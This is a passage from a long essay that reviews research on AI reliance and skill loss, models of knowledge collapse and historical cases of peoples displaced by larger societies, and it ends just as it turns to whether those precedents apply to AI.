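Henrich and Muthukrishna think shared knowledge makes individuals cleverer, so they would object to treating dependence mainly as a weakness. A surgeon relies on toolmakers, anaesthetists and centuries of research, and can save people whom no self-sufficient person could. A surgeon who gave up this dependence would be able to do less and would be no freer.

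This is a convincing account of what people can do, but it leaves open who decides what they do. A person can become more capable while having less say. For example, a hospital can give a surgeon better equipment but take away the surgeon's choice of which patients to treat.

Dependence on others is less of a concern when it is mutual. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. If a potter needs a farmer's grain and the farmer needs the potter's jars, neither can easily dictate terms.

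An invented example shows how this can change. Suppose the two can produce goods worth 100 a year together. If they stopped trading, the farmer could produce 50 alone and the potter 20. The mathematician John Nash's solution to such bargaining problems gives each side what it could get elsewhere plus half of the gain from working together:

share = own alternative + ½ × (joint product − both alternatives)

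The gain is 100 − 50 − 20 = 30, so the farmer gets 65 and the potter 35. If a merchant then offers the farmer cheaper jars, raising the farmer's alternative to 75, the gain falls to 5 and the potter's share to 22.5. If the farmer's alternative rises above 80, no deal with the potter is worth making. The potter is as skilled as before and needs grain just as much, but has lost almost all bargaining power because the farmer can get jars elsewhere.

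The reverse happened in England after the Black Death of 1348–49, which killed at least a third of the population. Landowners had trouble replacing workers, who demanded higher pay. Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages down, but real wages rose substantially over the following century. They rose because employers had fewer people to choose from, not because the survivors had become more self-sufficient.

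Bargaining power also depends on whether people act together. A landowner could replace one farm worker much more easily than all of them, which is why a strike can succeed where a single resignation would not. The reply that dependence is mutual is therefore strong for workers as a group, as long as somebody still needs their work. It is much weaker for someone in King's position at Cooper Creek, because his hosts would have lost almost nothing if they had stopped feeding him.

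## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills?

Satellite navigation takes over one kind of mental work, whereas an AI chatbot can solve equations, write essays and repair computer code. Someone who relies on a chatbot could therefore get less practice at many skills at once. In most experiments on this, some people do a task with AI and others do it without, and then everyone takes a test without AI. The test usually shows whether the AI users learned less, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

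### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with AI help in mathematics at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part over four 90-minute sessions. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

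The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when its users later worked without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127%, but its users then did about as well in the exam as students without AI, so they seem to have learned no more than their classmates. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning.

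This is good evidence, because access to AI was assigned at random and the students were learning a normal school subject. But four sessions are too few to show whether students would have used the chatbot differently after a disappointing exam.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect among people solving fraction problems. In one experiment, 585 people first tried three easy problems alone. Some then did 11 more with an AI assistant that already had the answers, while the others worked without AI. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had had access to the assistant solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%.

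An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but this was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could pass that check with AI's help. The improved version also provides little evidence that AI makes people give up sooner. People who had been given the assistant skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may not have bothered to try once the help was gone.

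### Programmers, doctors and essay writers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, ran a similar trial with programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for anything, including the complete answer.

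People who had done coding tasks with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without it, while those who had worked without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group was not reliably faster at the tasks. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

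In a first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then recruited people elsewhere and checked recordings of their screens. The main trial was small and tested people right after a single session, so it can't show how much they would have learned over months of work. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents, which need fewer instructions and so leave users with less to think about.

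The best-known evidence that people can lose an established skill comes from Poland, where doctors began using AI during colonoscopies to spot precancerous growths. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,400 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, either before it was introduced or several months after. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

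However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to be examined with AI. They accounted for age and sex, but patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed in other ways, or the doctors may have been busier. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring on the same question. It is therefore unsettled whether AI weakens doctors' existing skills.

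In an essay-writing study that attracted more attention than any of these, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people who wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without tools. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Only 18 people remained for the last session, in which those who had been using ChatGPT were still less engaged when they wrote without it.

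Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe this as brain damage. The results don't support that description, because we would expect a person's brain activity to differ while a machine does most of their writing. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise its small sample, its analysis of the brain signals and inconsistencies in its reported results.

### Ten years of mathematics practice

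The largest study of AI and learning, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), uses records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require them to move points on a graph, which are much harder to give to one. If students were using AI, results on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

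By 2025, the time college students spent on word problems had fallen by 27% relative to graph problems. It had fallen by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. College students taking supervised tests showed no such drop.

The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers from supervised college placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 60% of word problems right would now get about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting answers from AI.

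Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI. Their figures for study time and test results come from separate records, so they can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who later did badly. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Still, other explanations don't easily account for the whole pattern. If this generation of students were simply worse at mathematics, their results should not have improved so much when they were unsupervised.

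### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI, with any tool they liked. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

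These gains are modest. The first test had five questions, so a gain of 7.2 points is about a third of a question. But the results show that a chatbot without special safeguards can help people learn. An older experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found that people given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with less than 2% for people given no help.

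Some people's own skills also improve after they use AI at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. Senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than lawyers in the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The raters did not know which group had produced the work, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it.

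Games provide evidence over a longer period. Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, while those at world-champion level did not improve. In Go, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Their moves improved after programs surpassed humans, and they more often tried moves that nobody had played before. Some of this improvement may come from memorising the programs' opening moves, but players still had to finish their games without the programs' help.

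### Answers or explanations

People seem to learn with AI if they still do the work that teaches them. Three of the experiments recorded how participants used AI, and the table shows how those participants later performed without it.

| Study | AI did the work | AI gave hints or explanations | No access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, problems solved | 65% | 76% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin, average quiz scores | 24–39% | 65–86% | 67% |
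| Contractor and Reyes, test a week later, in standard deviations from the group without AI | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |

The groups are small. Shen and Tamkin's have two to seven people each, and both differences that Contractor and Reyes found could be due to chance. Participants also chose how to use AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, more than people who never had it. An assistant they didn't use can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably already more able or more determined.

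Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards different uses of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, steering learners towards hints, guided questions or note-taking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Advice alone may not be enough, since in one of the other two, students who got written guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

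Contractor and Reyes's students all had 35 minutes, and most used all of it, so AI could only change how they spent the time. Students at home can stop once AI gives them the answer, so they may also spend less time working.

People also have more reason to learn if they will have to perform without AI. Chess players can't use a computer during a tournament, so they benefit only from what they remember and understand. Yao looked for a similar effect among 10,419 competitive programmers. Those whose practice looked more AI-assisted, with fewer failed attempts, improved slightly more slowly. Among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI, the relationship was weaker and could have been chance. But Yao inferred AI use from the pattern of attempts, and the contests may have selected people who already practised well.

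### From personal effort to shared knowledge

A programmer who struggles with a bug and posts the solution online helps others who run into the same bug later. If AI fixes the bug instead, the programmer saves time but may have nothing to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society loses knowledge this way, even though everyone in it gets good advice.

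The model has two kinds of knowledge. In an example from Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), someone with savings to invest needs general knowledge about shares and bonds, and specific knowledge about their own plans and how much risk they can bear. The model then works as follows:

1. People learn both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. They decide how much effort to make by what they gain themselves, which is better specific knowledge.
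2. The general knowledge they produce along the way goes into a common stock, which the next generation inherits.
3. AI gives each person accurate specific advice, so people make less effort.
4. Less general knowledge enters the stock, while some of the old knowledge goes out of date.
5. Specific knowledge is less useful without general knowledge, so the next generation has even less reason to make an effort.

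In simplified form, the stock changes like this:

next stock = 1 ÷ [d + 1 ÷ (stock + contribution)]

Here the stock measures how accurately people know the general facts, the contribution is what one generation adds, and d is how quickly the world changes. If d is 0.1 and the stock is 5, a contribution of 5 keeps the stock steady, because 1 ÷ (0.1 + 1/(5 + 5)) = 5. If AI reduces the contribution to 3, the next stock is about 4.4. If every later generation also contributed 3, the stock would level off at about 4.2. Knowledge would disappear altogether only if contributions kept falling as the stock fell.

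This depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward. The model measures their response by an elasticity, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock is already very small, halving it has two effects:

- The contribution needed to maintain the stock falls to about a quarter.
- The reward for effort falls by a factor of √2, so effort falls by a factor of (√2)^ε.

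If ε is 2, effort falls to half its original level, which is more than enough to maintain the smaller stock of knowledge, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. The dividing line is ε = 4, where effort is just enough to maintain the stock. At that value, effort falls to a quarter, because (√2)⁴ = 4.

When ε is above 4, the outcome also depends on the accuracy of AI's advice. Below a certain accuracy, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above that accuracy, every society loses it all. Henrich's model of Tasmania has a similar threshold, although in that model the problem is too few learners. When ε is below 4, a society doesn't lose all its general knowledge, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

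People's welfare can therefore rise and then fall as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the accuracy of AI's personal advice, if necessary after a period with no such advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this politically infeasible and recommends better ways to pool knowledge that people have checked. In the model, better pooling always helps.

### How likely is a collapse?

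An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, because it means that a 10% smaller reward would reduce effort by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real elasticity, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that so much depends on a number nobody has measured. The elasticity probably varies between fields. Doctors, for example, need years of training to get a licence, so they can't easily stop learning when AI gives good advice.

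Another weakness is that only people produce general knowledge in the main model. AI already produces it in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore add a version in which AI contributes a steady amount of it. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. AI's contributions also encourage people to learn more, by making specific knowledge more useful. In a further version, AI also becomes better at pooling what people discover. Very accurate AI still destroys the stock in that version, but only if pooling improves slowly enough.

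The model also assumes that specific advice is useless to someone without general knowledge. But a patient can take the right pill without knowing any medicine. Similarly, if an AI system had both kinds of knowledge and told savers the best investment, they could become more ignorant and still make good decisions, as long as the AI stayed accurate and served their interests.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and has no overlap between generations. Real societies include people who enjoy learning whatever the reward, and older people who can teach what the young have neglected. Both groups should slow a collapse, but they wouldn't prevent one if the young stopped learning for long enough.

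There is some evidence that people share less knowledge than before. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar pattern on Wikipedia for subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But fewer posts don't always mean a loss of knowledge, because many questions repeat old ones. A better measure would be how many new problems people solve and explain in public.

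A society can also lose skills by giving beginners too little to do. Yao mentions robotic surgery, which let an expert control the operation from a console and left trainees with less to do, so some had to find other ways to learn. Enrique Ide, whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, models the same problem in firms that automate junior jobs. Each firm saves money, but fewer beginners work beside experts and learn what nobody has written down. This could happen even if AI made existing experts better at their work.

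### Skill and power

People need skill to supervise a machine. Shen and Tamkin point out that engineers must be able to read code and find errors to check what AI writes, and their AI group's weakest skill was finding errors. A manager who can't recognise a bad answer may have the authority to reject it but no basis for doing so. Keeping a skill also makes it easier to refuse a provider.

However, most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and with more practice participants could probably have learned what they missed. It is also unclear whether the effects grow over time. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer courses. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a population,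 because records of AI use don't measure what people can do without it. Fan proposes linking these records, with users' consent, to tests taken without AI.

Even a large and lasting loss of skill would not by itself show that people had lost power. A company director who can't write code or read a contract can still decide what programmers and lawyers do. People can also lose power while their skills improve. Professional Go players got better after AlphaGo, but programs now evaluate moves better than they do. Workers could keep all their skills and still lose bargaining power to AI, as the potter did to a merchant with cheaper jars. Lost skills would matter more if people later wanted to take the work back from AI, because they would first have to relearn how to do it.

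## What happened to peoples who met a larger society?

Another part of the argument from agriculture is that societies with more knowledge displaced those with less. These encounters are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: what advantage the newcomers had, how fast they spread, how much of the earlier people's ancestry and culture survived, and whether the newcomers prevailed through births, violence, disease, marriage or imitation.

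Ancient DNA is best for tracing ancestry. It can show that a people left few descendants but rarely why, because a massacre, an epidemic and a slightly lower birth rate over many generations can all have the same genetic result.

### How a small group can replace a larger one

Modern humans arrived in Europe about 45,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). Neanderthals had lived there for more than 300,000 years and at first greatly outnumbered the newcomers.

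Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, investigated how a small group could have won. They started from the Lotka–Volterra model, which ecologists use for species that compete for the same resources. For each group:

growth = r × N × [1 − (N + c × M) ÷ K]

N is the size of the group, M is the size of the rival group, and r is how fast the group grows when food is plentiful. K, the carrying capacity, is the number of people the group could feed from the land if it had no rival. The competition coefficient, c, measures how much one member of the rival group reduces the group's food, compared with one more member of its own.

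Gilpin and colleagues added culture to this model. People who can trap fish as well as hunt deer can feed more people from the same valley, so K rises with a group's level of culture. Culture in turn depends on population, roughly like this:

change in culture = new ideas per person × N − share of culture forgotten × culture

A larger population supports more culture, which in turn supports a larger population. Two equally intelligent groups can settle at different levels, one small with simple tools and the other large with elaborate ones.

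An invented example shows how the larger group can lose. Suppose 10,000 Neanderthals live on land that can feed exactly 10,000 at their level of culture. Then 500 modern humans arrive with methods that could feed 15,000 on the same land. Both groups want the same food, so c is 1, and both can grow by at most 1% a year.

1. The land now holds 10,500 people, which is 5% too many for the Neanderthals' way of life. Their population shrinks by 0.05% a year, or about five people.
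2. The same total is only 70% of what the newcomers' methods could support, so they grow by 0.3% a year.
3. As the newcomers multiply, the total stays above 10,000, and the Neanderthals never get a chance to recover.

Even without any killing, the newcomers equal the Neanderthals in number after a little over 800 years. About 1,000 years later, Neanderthals make up only 1% of the population.

The 500 newcomers may be too few to maintain an elaborate culture. In the example, they need more than 700 years to grow to 5,000. If they forget their better methods before then, they lose their advantage. Gilpin and colleagues accordingly found that the smaller group is more likely to win if populations grow faster than culture changes.

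The smaller group is also more likely to win if its competitive strength depends on the difference in culture, for example because better-armed hunters take more of the shared game. As the newcomers' cultural advantage grows, they compete more strongly, which increases their advantage further. With this feedback, an even smaller founding group can displace the residents, according to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*.

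The model shows that a cultural advantage could have been enough, but not that modern humans had one. *Neandertals revised* argues that the cultural gap was probably smaller than researchers once thought. Other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without such a gap. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) suggests that Neanderthals might have died out simply because there were so few of them. Small populations suffer from inbreeding and runs of bad luck, and their members may struggle to find mates. Discover Magazine's *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery* describes a model in which modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals without having any biological advantage.

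Small numbers alone don't easily explain when Neanderthals disappeared, because they had survived for so long before modern humans came. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that in one set of simulations, only competition could reproduce such a rapid disappearance. Feldman told Stanford News that there was presumably a lot of violence, but *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that researchers have not substantiated direct confrontations.

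### Farmers in Europe

Farmers from what is now Turkey had a clearer advantage, because they could feed more people from good land than foragers could. They spread across most of Europe between about 6500 and 4000 BC and mixed with the foragers they met. Their arrival replaced 70–100% of local ancestry, according to *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026).

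The wetlands and river valleys around the lower Rhine and Meuse were an exception. Farmers settled the fertile soils just to the south around 5500 BC. Yet Olalde and colleagues studied DNA from 112 people in the region and found that about half the wetlanders' ancestry still came from foragers some 3,000 years after the forager share had fallen much lower in most of Europe.

The DNA also shows that the farmers' ancestry came in through women who joined forager communities. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, while mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children. All 43 men in this part of the analysis had Y chromosomes from forager lineages, but 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. The women probably brought knowledge of farming with them, though DNA can't show whether they came willingly.

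The wetlands were poorly suited to the earliest farmers' methods but rich in fish and game. The wetlanders kept hunting, fishing and gathering for more than a thousand years after they took up farming. The next newcomers were the Corded Ware people, whose ancestors included herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The wetlanders used Corded Ware pottery but not the burial customs. Of three people from this period, two had only 12–16% Corded Ware ancestry and the third had none.

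This long continuity ended after 2500 BC with the arrival of the Bell Beaker people, named after their bell-shaped pots. They descended mostly from Corded Ware people, and their arrival replaced 82–87% of the wetlanders' ancestry. They farmed but also hunted, and either came from a similar landscape or learned from the locals how to live in this one, so the wetlands no longer protected the people who lived there.

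Bell Beaker people then crossed to Britain, where they replaced 90–100% of the earlier ancestry. The people they replaced had built Stonehenge and were descended from farmers who had almost completely replaced Britain's foragers about 1,500 years before. The newcomers kept using monuments like Stonehenge for some time, so parts of the older culture continued after nearly all of the ancestry had been replaced.

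Olalde and colleagues don't know what set off this migration. Disease may have contributed. In 2024 Frederik Seersholm and colleagues reported plague bacteria in about 17% of 108 people from Scandinavia's Neolithic period. But Britons at the time of the Bell Beaker migration cremated their dead, which destroyed the DNA that could show whether they had plague.

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* reports that farmers replaced most of Denmark's foragers, and that people with steppe ancestry replaced most of the farmers about a thousand years later. Foragers lasted much longer elsewhere around the Baltic. Early farmers never contributed much ancestry to people on parts of the Baltic coast, and some foragers in Scandinavia lived alongside farmers until the early third millennium BC.

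### The Bantu expansion

Bantu speakers began to spread from western Africa 6,000 to 4,000 years ago. They took farming with them and came to use iron, according to *Genome-Wide SNP Analysis of Southern African Populations*. *Migration and Interaction in a Contact Zone* reports that they reached different parts of southern Africa between 2,000 and 1,200 years ago. Measured in a straight line, they spread about a kilometre a year. Today some 350 million people speak more than 500 Bantu languages.

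*The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence that Bantu speakers migrated, rather than their languages spreading only as neighbours learned them. When a small group leaves to found a settlement, it takes only part of its home population's genetic variety. If its descendants do the same, variety should fall with distance from the homeland. DNA from 1,763 people showed this pattern among Bantu speakers.

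The migrants also had children with the people they met. Bantu speakers in the Democratic Republic of Congo have some ancestry from rainforest foragers, and those further south have some from the Khoe-San, southern Africa's earlier foragers and herders. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* dates such mixing in Mozambique to about 1,300 years ago, and more extensive mixing in South Africa and southern Botswana to about 600 to 750 years ago.

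Henrich told Patel that the Bantu expansion eliminated many hunter-gatherer populations and left remnants in the Congo, the Kalahari and Tanzania. Foraging disappeared as a way of life across most of the region, but many foragers have descendants among today's Bantu speakers. Some of their culture survived too. Xhosa and Zulu, both Bantu languages, contain click consonants borrowed from Khoe-San languages.

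Culture and ancestry don't always survive together. The Damara of Namibia resemble Bantu speakers genetically, but they speak a Khoe-San language and used to live by foraging and keeping small livestock.

### The Inuit and the Dorset

The Dorset people of Arctic Canada and Greenland seem to have left almost no descendants. According to *The genetic prehistory of the New World Arctic* (2014), they and their predecessors, together called the Paleo-Inuit, survived in near-isolation for more than 4,000 years and vanished about 700 years ago. The Thule, ancestors of today's Inuit, had begun spreading east from Alaska about a century earlier. They probably reached Greenland within a century or two, much faster than farmers spread through Europe or Africa.

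Henrich attributes the Thule's success to a combination of tools (bows and arrows, dog sleds and whaling boats) and customs that kept distant groups in contact. *Specialized sledge dogs accompanied Inuit dispersal across the North American Arctic* (Ameen, Feuerborn and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for the dog sleds.

The Dorset had no bows. Henrich thinks they lost technology as they spread out, their languages diverged, and their groups stopped meeting, much as he thinks happened in Tasmania. Archaeological evidence partly supports this, because earlier Paleo-Inuit had both bows and drills. If Henrich is right, Dorset groups had already lost contact with one another before they met the Thule.

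The Dorset may also have declined for reasons other than the Thule. *Sedimentary biomarkers and bone specimens reveal a history of prehistoric occupation* reports that their presence in the High Arctic declined between about AD 750 and 1250. Most of this decline happened before the Thule arrived, so the Thule can't have caused that part.

The evidence doesn't establish Henrich's claim that the Inuit exterminated the Dorset. Maanasa Raghavan, who led the 2014 genetic study, told the Anchorage Daily News (2014) that researchers aren't sure what happened and that violence and disease are both hypotheses. Some researchers still think the two peoples mixed, according to *Bidirectional dispersals during the peopling of the North American Arctic*, although most genetic studies point to complete replacement. *Uncovering the Genetic History of the Present-Day Greenlandic Population* found no convincing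 sign of Dorset ancestry in East Greenland. The Thule did adopt Dorset styles of harpoon head, but they may have copied them from objects left at abandoned sites.

The table compares the cases. Where the route is unknown, the size of the genetic change gives little help in choosing between the possibilities.

| Earlier people | Newcomers' advantage | Time taken | Ancestry that survived | Likely route |
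|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Perhaps better tools or larger groups | About 5,000 years | About 2% in people outside Africa | Unknown, with some interbreeding |
| Foragers in most of Europe | More food from good land | About 2,500 years across the continent | 0–30% | Births and some marriage |
| Rhine–Meuse wetlanders, before 2500 BC | Farming, of limited use there | Never displaced in this period | About 50% | Marriage and imitation |
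| Farmers in Britain | Unknown | A few centuries | 0–10% | Unknown, perhaps disease |
| Foragers in central and southern Africa | Farming and iron | About 3,000 years | Varies by region | Births and marriage |
| Dorset | Bows, sleds, whaling and wide contacts | About a century | Little or none | Unknown |

Disease is best documented in the Americas, where people had no immunity to smallpox or measles when Europeans brought them. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* compiles mitochondrial DNA from 27,507 ancient and modern people. Among modern members of Indigenous communities, about 2% of maternal lineages in South America fall outside the four main native groups, whereas 58% in the Caribbean are non-native. The Caribbean figure comes from about 50 people, and according to the study, such data are not a formal test of population replacement. Still, the figure fits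 the historical record of population collapse on the islands.

### How some peoples persisted

The competition model can also show when a weaker group survives. If newcomers mostly use different land or food, each of them takes less from the residents, and c is smaller. The residents survive if:

c × newcomers' carrying capacity < residents' carrying capacity

The next table is again about the invented residents, whose way of life could support 10,000 people. Its numbers are based on the assumptions that each group affects the other equally and that culture no longer changes.

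| Newcomers' capacity | Competition (c) | Residents in the end | Newcomers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.5 | 3,300 | 13,300 |
| 15,000 | 0.2 | 7,300 | 13,500 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 25,000 |

The last row shows that land the newcomers don't much want is only a temporary refuge for residents if the newcomers' population can keep growing. Each newcomer takes no more from the residents than before, but eventually there are enough newcomers to take everything. A refuge can also fail because the newcomers learn to use it, as Bell Beaker people did in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands. Even Neanderthals may have benefited from good land for a time. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links how long Neanderthals lived beside modern humans to how many plant-eating animals the land could support.

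Other peoples persisted because the newcomers needed something from them. The Agta get much of their food by trading meat and fish to farmers. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how Native peoples around the Great Lakes kept considerable power from about 1650 to 1815. The French and British empires each wanted their furs and needed them as allies against the other. After 1815 the fur trade mattered less and the rivalry between the empires faded, so American settlers could take the land without losing anything they valued.

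Being needed didn't protect people whom the newcomers could replace. Spanish colonists in the Caribbean depended on Indigenous workers but worked them brutally in mines and on farms. When epidemics and overwork killed most of them, the colonists brought in enslaved Africans to replace them.

Adopting the newcomers' ways also sometimes worked. Japan copied Western industry, weapons and law after 1868 and avoided being colonised. But it was far from Europe and already had over 30 million people and a strong state. The Cherokee of the American South-East tried much the same thing on a smaller scale. By 1828 they had a written constitution, a newspaper in their own script, and farms like those of their white neighbours. But their neighbours still wanted the land, and ten years later the United States forced the Cherokee west in a removal that killed thousands.

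The people of Picuris Pueblo in New Mexico stayed where they were. *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest* compares DNA from 16 people buried there 500 to 700 years ago with DNA from 13 living members, and finds that the community has lasted through Spanish, Mexican and American rule. In 1680 the Pueblo peoples joined together and drove the Spanish out of New Mexico for 12 years, and Spanish rule was somewhat milder after it returned. One community isn't enough evidence to tell how much this joint resistance helped, since many others resisted and lost their land.

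### Does the more capable side always win?

The more capable society does not always win, if "more capable" means having more people, wealth or technology. The Mongols, who numbered perhaps a million, completed their conquest of China in 1279. China had about a hundred times as many people, and its workshops made gunpowder weapons and huge quantities of iron. The Mongols took over the government but did not replace the population, and the Chinese drove them out less than a century later.

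Expanding peoples can also fail without losing to a rival. In 2024 Arev Sümer and colleagues published DNA from some of the first modern humans in Europe, who lived in Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were still in the region. This group has no known living descendants. The Thule abandoned much of the High Arctic about 500 years ago, when more summer sea ice made bowhead whales harder to find. Henrich sees history as a series of expansions and collapses.

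"The more capable side wins" becomes true by definition if we redefine capability to fit the winner after every surprising result. Saying that the Mongols won because they were more capable at war, which was what mattered, is this kind of adjustment, even though it may be true.

Greenland shows how hard it would have been to choose the right measure in advance. An observer in AD 1200 could have compared the Norse, who had iron, cattle, writing and trade with Europe, with the Thule Inuit, who had sleds and skin boats. The observer would probably have expected the Norse to last longer, but the Inuit survived. With hindsight it is easy to say that the abilities that counted were hunting whales and making warm clothing.

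The same problem affects the cultural explanation of Neanderthal extinction. Gilpin and colleagues assume a cultural difference and work out its consequences. If the main reason to believe the difference was large is that Neanderthals disappeared, their disappearance can't also be evidence that the difference mattered. A fair test would measure something like population density or the variety of tools before two peoples met, and check whether it predicted the result.

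Such a test would also need to include failed expansions, which leave few traces. Suppose 100 small groups with better tools moved into occupied land, and 20 replaced the residents while the other 80 starved, went home or merged with their neighbours. Researchers who could detect only the 20 replacements would conclude that groups with better tools always replace the residents, when only a fifth of them did.

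The known cases are not independent either. The Bell Beaker migrations to the Netherlands and Britain were parts of one expansion, as were hundreds of meetings between Bantu speakers and foragers. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such related cases are worth:

independent cases = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. Ten encounters whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Europe's many overseas conquests are correlated because they shared the same ships, guns and diseases.

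Farmers' expansions into foragers' land are the best evidence for a general pattern, because farming began separately in several parts of the world. Farmers spread from the Near East into Europe, from western Africa to the south of the continent, and from Taiwan into the islands of South-East Asia. In each region they became the majority on most land that suited their crops, and foragers lasted longest where those crops grew poorly. This supports the narrower claim that a group that can feed many more people from the same land usually ends up with most of it, even if its members are no cleverer than their neighbours and know no more overall.

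## Do these precedents apply to AI?

AI systems don't eat, so they can't have the advantage over people that farmers had over foragers, although their data centres use land, electricity and water. If farming is a guide to AI, it must be through something more general, such as how knowledge builds up in a population or what happens to people once a system no longer needs them. Researchers who have applied ideas about evolution to AI disagree about what to expect.

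### A larger collective brain

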